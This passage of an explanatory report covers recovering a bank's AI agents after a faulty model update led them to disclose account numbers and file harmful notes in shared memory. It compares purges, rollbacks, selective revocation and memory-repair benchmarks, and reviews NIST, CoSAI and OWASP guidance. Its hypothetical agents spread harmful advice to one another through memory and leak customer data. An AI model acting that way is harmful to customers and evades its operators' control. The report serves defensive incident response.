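A quick test can change the decision. With a recurrence cost of 100, the purge alone is better if the model has less than a 25% chance of being faulty. As calculated earlier, two clean runs by an isolated agent would lower that chance from 50% to about 9%, and the purge alone would then cost about 19. If the agent instead misbehaves in its first run, the store still has a 44% chance of being contaminated. Repairing only the model would cost about 64, so the bank should still repair both.

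A perfect diagnosis would let the bank pay only for the repairs it needs, which cost 17 on average. The same 5% failure rate would bring the total to 22. The diagnosis would therefore be worth paying for only if it cost no more than 13, including any business the bank loses while its agents are idle.

### Why the agents must stay stopped

The bank should stop every agent before it begins either repair and keep them all stopped until both are finished. Suppose it purges the store first but keeps serving customers while it moves the agents back to the old model. If the move takes 24 hours, as OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback did, and proceeds at a steady rate, about 250 of the day's 500 chats still reach the faulty model. If one chat in 1,000 involves a locked account, there is about a 22% chance that at least one agent discloses a number and files a new note, which would leave the store contaminated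 when the rollback ends.

If the bank cannot stop its agents, it should disconnect the store, roll back the model, and then purge the notes. Purging last can also remove notes that the faulty model wrote before the rollback. If the store stays connected, agents may copy advice from the old notes into private files that the purge does not cover.

The same order makes sense if the bank uses an AI agent to clean the store. An agent running the faulty model might judge the bad notes useful and keep them, or write new ones as it works.

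#### One agent left behind

Suppose the bank repairs 49 agents and overlooks one, which handles ten chats a day. That agent has about a 63% chance of encountering a locked account within 100 days. When it does, it files a note in the store that the other 49 read, and they follow written advice even with the restored model. By then, the staff may not connect the new disclosures with an incident from three months earlier.

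This oversight is easy to make. OpenAI shut down the other versions of its July model, then found that one it had forgotten was still handling traffic. NIST warns that if responders search only superficially for other affected systems, an incident can continue on them indefinitely.

#### One backup restored

Restoring a backup can bring all the notes back at once. Suppose the bank saves a copy of the store on Monday night and a disk fails two weeks later. If staff restore Monday's copy, the agents can find all 30 notes again.

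NIST advises responders to check backups for signs of compromise before using them. A known file may reveal a harmful program, but staff checking the bank's notes would have to recognise the same advice in any wording, including in summaries. It may be safer to clean the backups during the incident or mark them as unsafe. The bank should also replace any saved software image that starts new agents on the faulty model.

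### Removing bad memories without losing good ones

Wiping every memory is simple, but the agents would lose the bank's policies and whatever they had learned about its customers. The alternative, selective repair, removes only the bad memories. It succeeded in 56.1% of cases in *MemSecBench* (July 2026).

The researchers let ordinary tasks introduce harmful content into an agent's memory, then gave the agent a general clean-up request that did not identify the content. Agents removed or neutralised the bad memory in 86.3% of cases but kept every required good memory in only 62.5%. Losing even one required memory counted as a failure. The task was also harder than the bank's, because the bank already has an example of the bad advice.

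Success depended heavily on the software around the model. The table gives selective repair rates for one memory system, A-MEM, with two agent programs.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.6% | 21.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 89.4% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 24.0% |

The researchers ran each case only once per combination, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A bank can't rely on a repair rate measured with different agent software, even if the model and memory system are the same.

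In the decision example, if a purge misses the bad memory 13.7% of the time and the store is at fault with probability 0.7, the combined remedy fails in about 9.6% of cases, even with a perfect model repair. Its expected cost rises from 35 to about 40, still well below the alternatives. The new figure does not include the loss of good memories.

#### Harm mixed into a useful memory

Some memories are partly useful and partly harmful. Agent 4's note might explain correctly how to reset a customer's login and then recommend giving out the account number. Deleting the note would also delete the explanation.

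*memorywire* (2026) reports a recovery test with 30 harmful memory entries of five kinds. The score combines how much of the harm a method removes, how much useful memory it keeps and how well it prevents the harm from returning. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Records of where each entry came from and the ability to restore an earlier state of the store helped most. Searching for suspicious content scored only 0.036 out of 1, because false but plausible statements looked normal.

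Every automatic method designed to spare good memories failed on entries that mixed a harmful instruction with legitimate information, so the system sets these entries aside for a person to review. At the bank, a reviewer could keep the login explanation and remove the last line, but this would take much longer than deleting the note.

Other methods look for the memories that influence the agent's behaviour. After harm has occurred, *MemAudit* (2026) ranks memories for removal by testing how they affect the outcome and looking for unusual patterns among them. Removing the suspicious memories substantially reduced attack success in its two test settings. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories while reinforcing good ones. This might preserve more useful information, but an agent could still follow a weakened note before it fades, so the bank would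 have to finish the process before restarting its agents.

Deletion also needs a follow-up test. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes After-DeleteBench, which compares agents that saw some information before its deletion with agents that never saw it. It tests whether agents can reconstruct the information, put it back into memory or recall it in a later session, all of which an ordinary search of the store could miss.

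### Selective revocation and replay

A more precise alternative to wiping is to undo only what came from the bad source. Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, describes a system that records which earlier material each stored memory was based on. Once an investigator has identified a bad source, the repair works as follows:

1. The software traces every memory and summary that derives from the source, directly or through other memories.
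2. It revokes them, so that agents can no longer use them.
3. It repeats only the writing steps that used revoked material, this time without that material.
4. If it can't safely repeat a step, it returns the whole memory to an earlier checkpoint and replays what happened after that.

In one example, an agent read a malicious file about travel expenses. It saved an instruction to consult a restricted document and a correct fact about contractors' daily meal limit. The repair revoked four stored items and repeated two writing steps. Afterwards, the agent used the public travel policy again and still remembered the meal limit.

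Uyar compared the method with simpler repairs, using rule-based software instead of a live model. The table gives results for agents that search their memory for relevant entries.

| Repair | Does the attack still work? | Accuracy on questions that need good memories | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0% | 8 |
| Full reset | No | 0% | 8 |
| Return to a checkpoint and replay everything since | No | 75% | 17 |
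| Selective replay | No | 75% | 9 |

An agent without any repair used eight calls on its later tasks, so the repair took about one call with selective replay and nine with full replay. Selective replay saved no calls for agents that kept a running summary, because the system always had to return to a checkpoint. A small confirmation test with a live 14-billion-parameter model covered only two of the search-based cases, with three runs each. The attack persisted in all six unrepaired runs and in none of the six repaired ones.

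The bank could use this method only if it had kept complete records of what each agent read before writing each note. Common agent frameworks do not keep these records by default, so many organisations would have to set up this logging before an incident.

Someone must also identify the right source. If the notes spread by contagion, revoking agent 17's note would remove the notes derived from it. If the faulty model made each agent file its note independently, the notes have no common source, and revoking agent 17's note would leave most of the others. The method also does not repair the model, and replay may involve the model writing memories again, so the bank should run replay with the repaired model.

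### What an older model can bring back

Returning to an earlier model undoes everything the update changed, not just the fault. If Sunday's update also made agents better at spotting forged identity documents, the rollback removes that improvement. The older model might also be more willing to follow a bad note, which would make any note the bank missed more dangerous.

Changing the model can also make good memories less useful. Goyal and Ray found that free-text notes do not always carry over well from one model to another, so the bank's agents might do worse after a rollback even if the purge preserved every useful note.

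These drawbacks are a reason to test the restored model on normal work as well as on locked accounts. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, calls for fully checking how a restored model functions and behaves. If the model has to change, the options include reverting to an earlier version, replacing it with a secure model and retraining it on verified data. Restricting the model's use and filtering its output can provide temporary protection.

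A bank that rents its model may not be able to choose between these. When an outside supplier is compromised, OWASP (2025) advises customers to get a written statement of what the supplier repaired and to compare the new version with known good behaviour. The bank may finish its purge in an hour, then wait days for the supplier and be tempted to restart the agents too early.

### When success no longer identifies the cause

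Suppose the bank makes both repairs and sees no disclosures for a month. Because the bank repaired both, that result is about equally likely whether the store, the model or both were at fault, so the chances remain close to the original 50%, 30% and 20%.

The bank may be content with that, but its supplier needs to know whether to retrain the model. If the update was faulty, other customers may still be using it, and the fault could return in the next one. If the model was sound, the bank may needlessly avoid useful updates for months.

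Responders learn more from a combined repair that fails than from one that works. If disclosures return after the bank has repaired both the model and the memory, it should look for a copy of a note or model that it missed, and for a fault in the instructions, tools or tasks.

The purge can also destroy evidence. Investigators can then no longer see which note agent 4 read, or test whether the faulty model follows it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) points out that a model will generally not give exactly the same output twice, so responders should also keep its original outputs.

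### Repair the service and investigate the copies

The bank can avoid most of this conflict by copying everything before it changes anything. Customers then get agents with both repairs, while investigators work with the old model and notes in a closed environment. A reasonable order is:

1. Stop all the agents, including scheduled jobs, and block writing to the store.
2. Copy the shared store, private memories, instructions, tools and logs, and preserve the exact model version.
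3. Restore or replace the model.
4. Clean the store, private memories, summaries and backups.
5. Test the repaired agents with locked accounts and with ordinary work.
6. Restart a few agents under close watch, then the rest.
7. Use the copies to find the cause.

The bank can use the copies to run the two-by-two experiment described earlier without exposing customers to the faulty agents. It can also do the hundreds of runs that a rare trigger requires, since nobody is waiting for the result.

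Copying extends the time the agents are stopped, but by much less than a full diagnosis would. If harm is still occurring, the bank should stop the agents first and decide what to copy afterwards. Stopping them usually leaves stored notes intact, although it may erase context that exists only in working memory.

The copies contain customers' account numbers, and anyone who connects the old store to a live agent could restart the incident. The bank should encrypt the copies, limit access to them and keep them off the network its agents use.

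A supplier may also withdraw the faulty model, leaving the bank with notes it cannot test. OpenAI preserved the package server's storage on 5 July, but outside investigators could not run experiments on the main model after OpenAI deactivated it. The supplier may therefore have to keep a restricted copy of the withdrawn model for testing.

### What official guidance covers

NIST's guide supports the general approach. It recommends weighing a quick recovery against a thorough investigation, fixing root causes before returning a restored system to production, and monitoring it afterwards. It also recommends considering how precise a repair needs to be, for example whether to restore only the affected files or all of them. But the guide's response and recovery tables mention neither AI models nor agent memory, so a bank that follows them has to work out for itself that an agent's notes need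 repair.

CoSAI's framework is much more specific. It tells responders to copy model weights and the state of vector databases, which many agents use to search their memory, before containing an incident. It covers restoring a secure version of the model, retraining it if its training data was involved, and redacting unsafe memories. Its verification steps include trying to reproduce the attack after the repair. It also recommends tracking whether user inputs enter later training data, which could help the bank keep Monday's chats out of the next model.

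The framework's sample playbook for memory attacks is less complete. After an alert, responders suspend access to the suspicious memory and isolate the current session. They then analyse the memory and delete or relabel the harmful records. If the attack affected how the agent plans, they also "retrain or reset agent state". The last step is to log the incident.

This playbook isolates one session, so a bank that followed only the playbook could leave 49 other agents running. The bank would also close the case without testing for recurrence, which the framework's general workflow calls for. Neither the playbook nor the workflow specifies whether to repair the model or the memory first, or includes a step to keep all the agents stopped until responders have repaired both.

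OWASP's incident guide has almost the opposite gap. It explains how attackers can poison the documents a model retrieves, but its repair checklists for attacks on AI systems and supply chains focus on models, training data and software. They include no step for cleaning an agent's memory or document store. Someone who followed them after a contagious incident could carefully restore and test the model and still leave it connected to the harmful notes.

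OWASP has since given memory more attention. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of major security risks for AI agents, has a separate entry for memory and context poisoning. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry describes the central problem as an agent carrying untrusted input into later work. To recover, the bank would still have to combine this entry with the older advice on models and decide the order of repairs itself.
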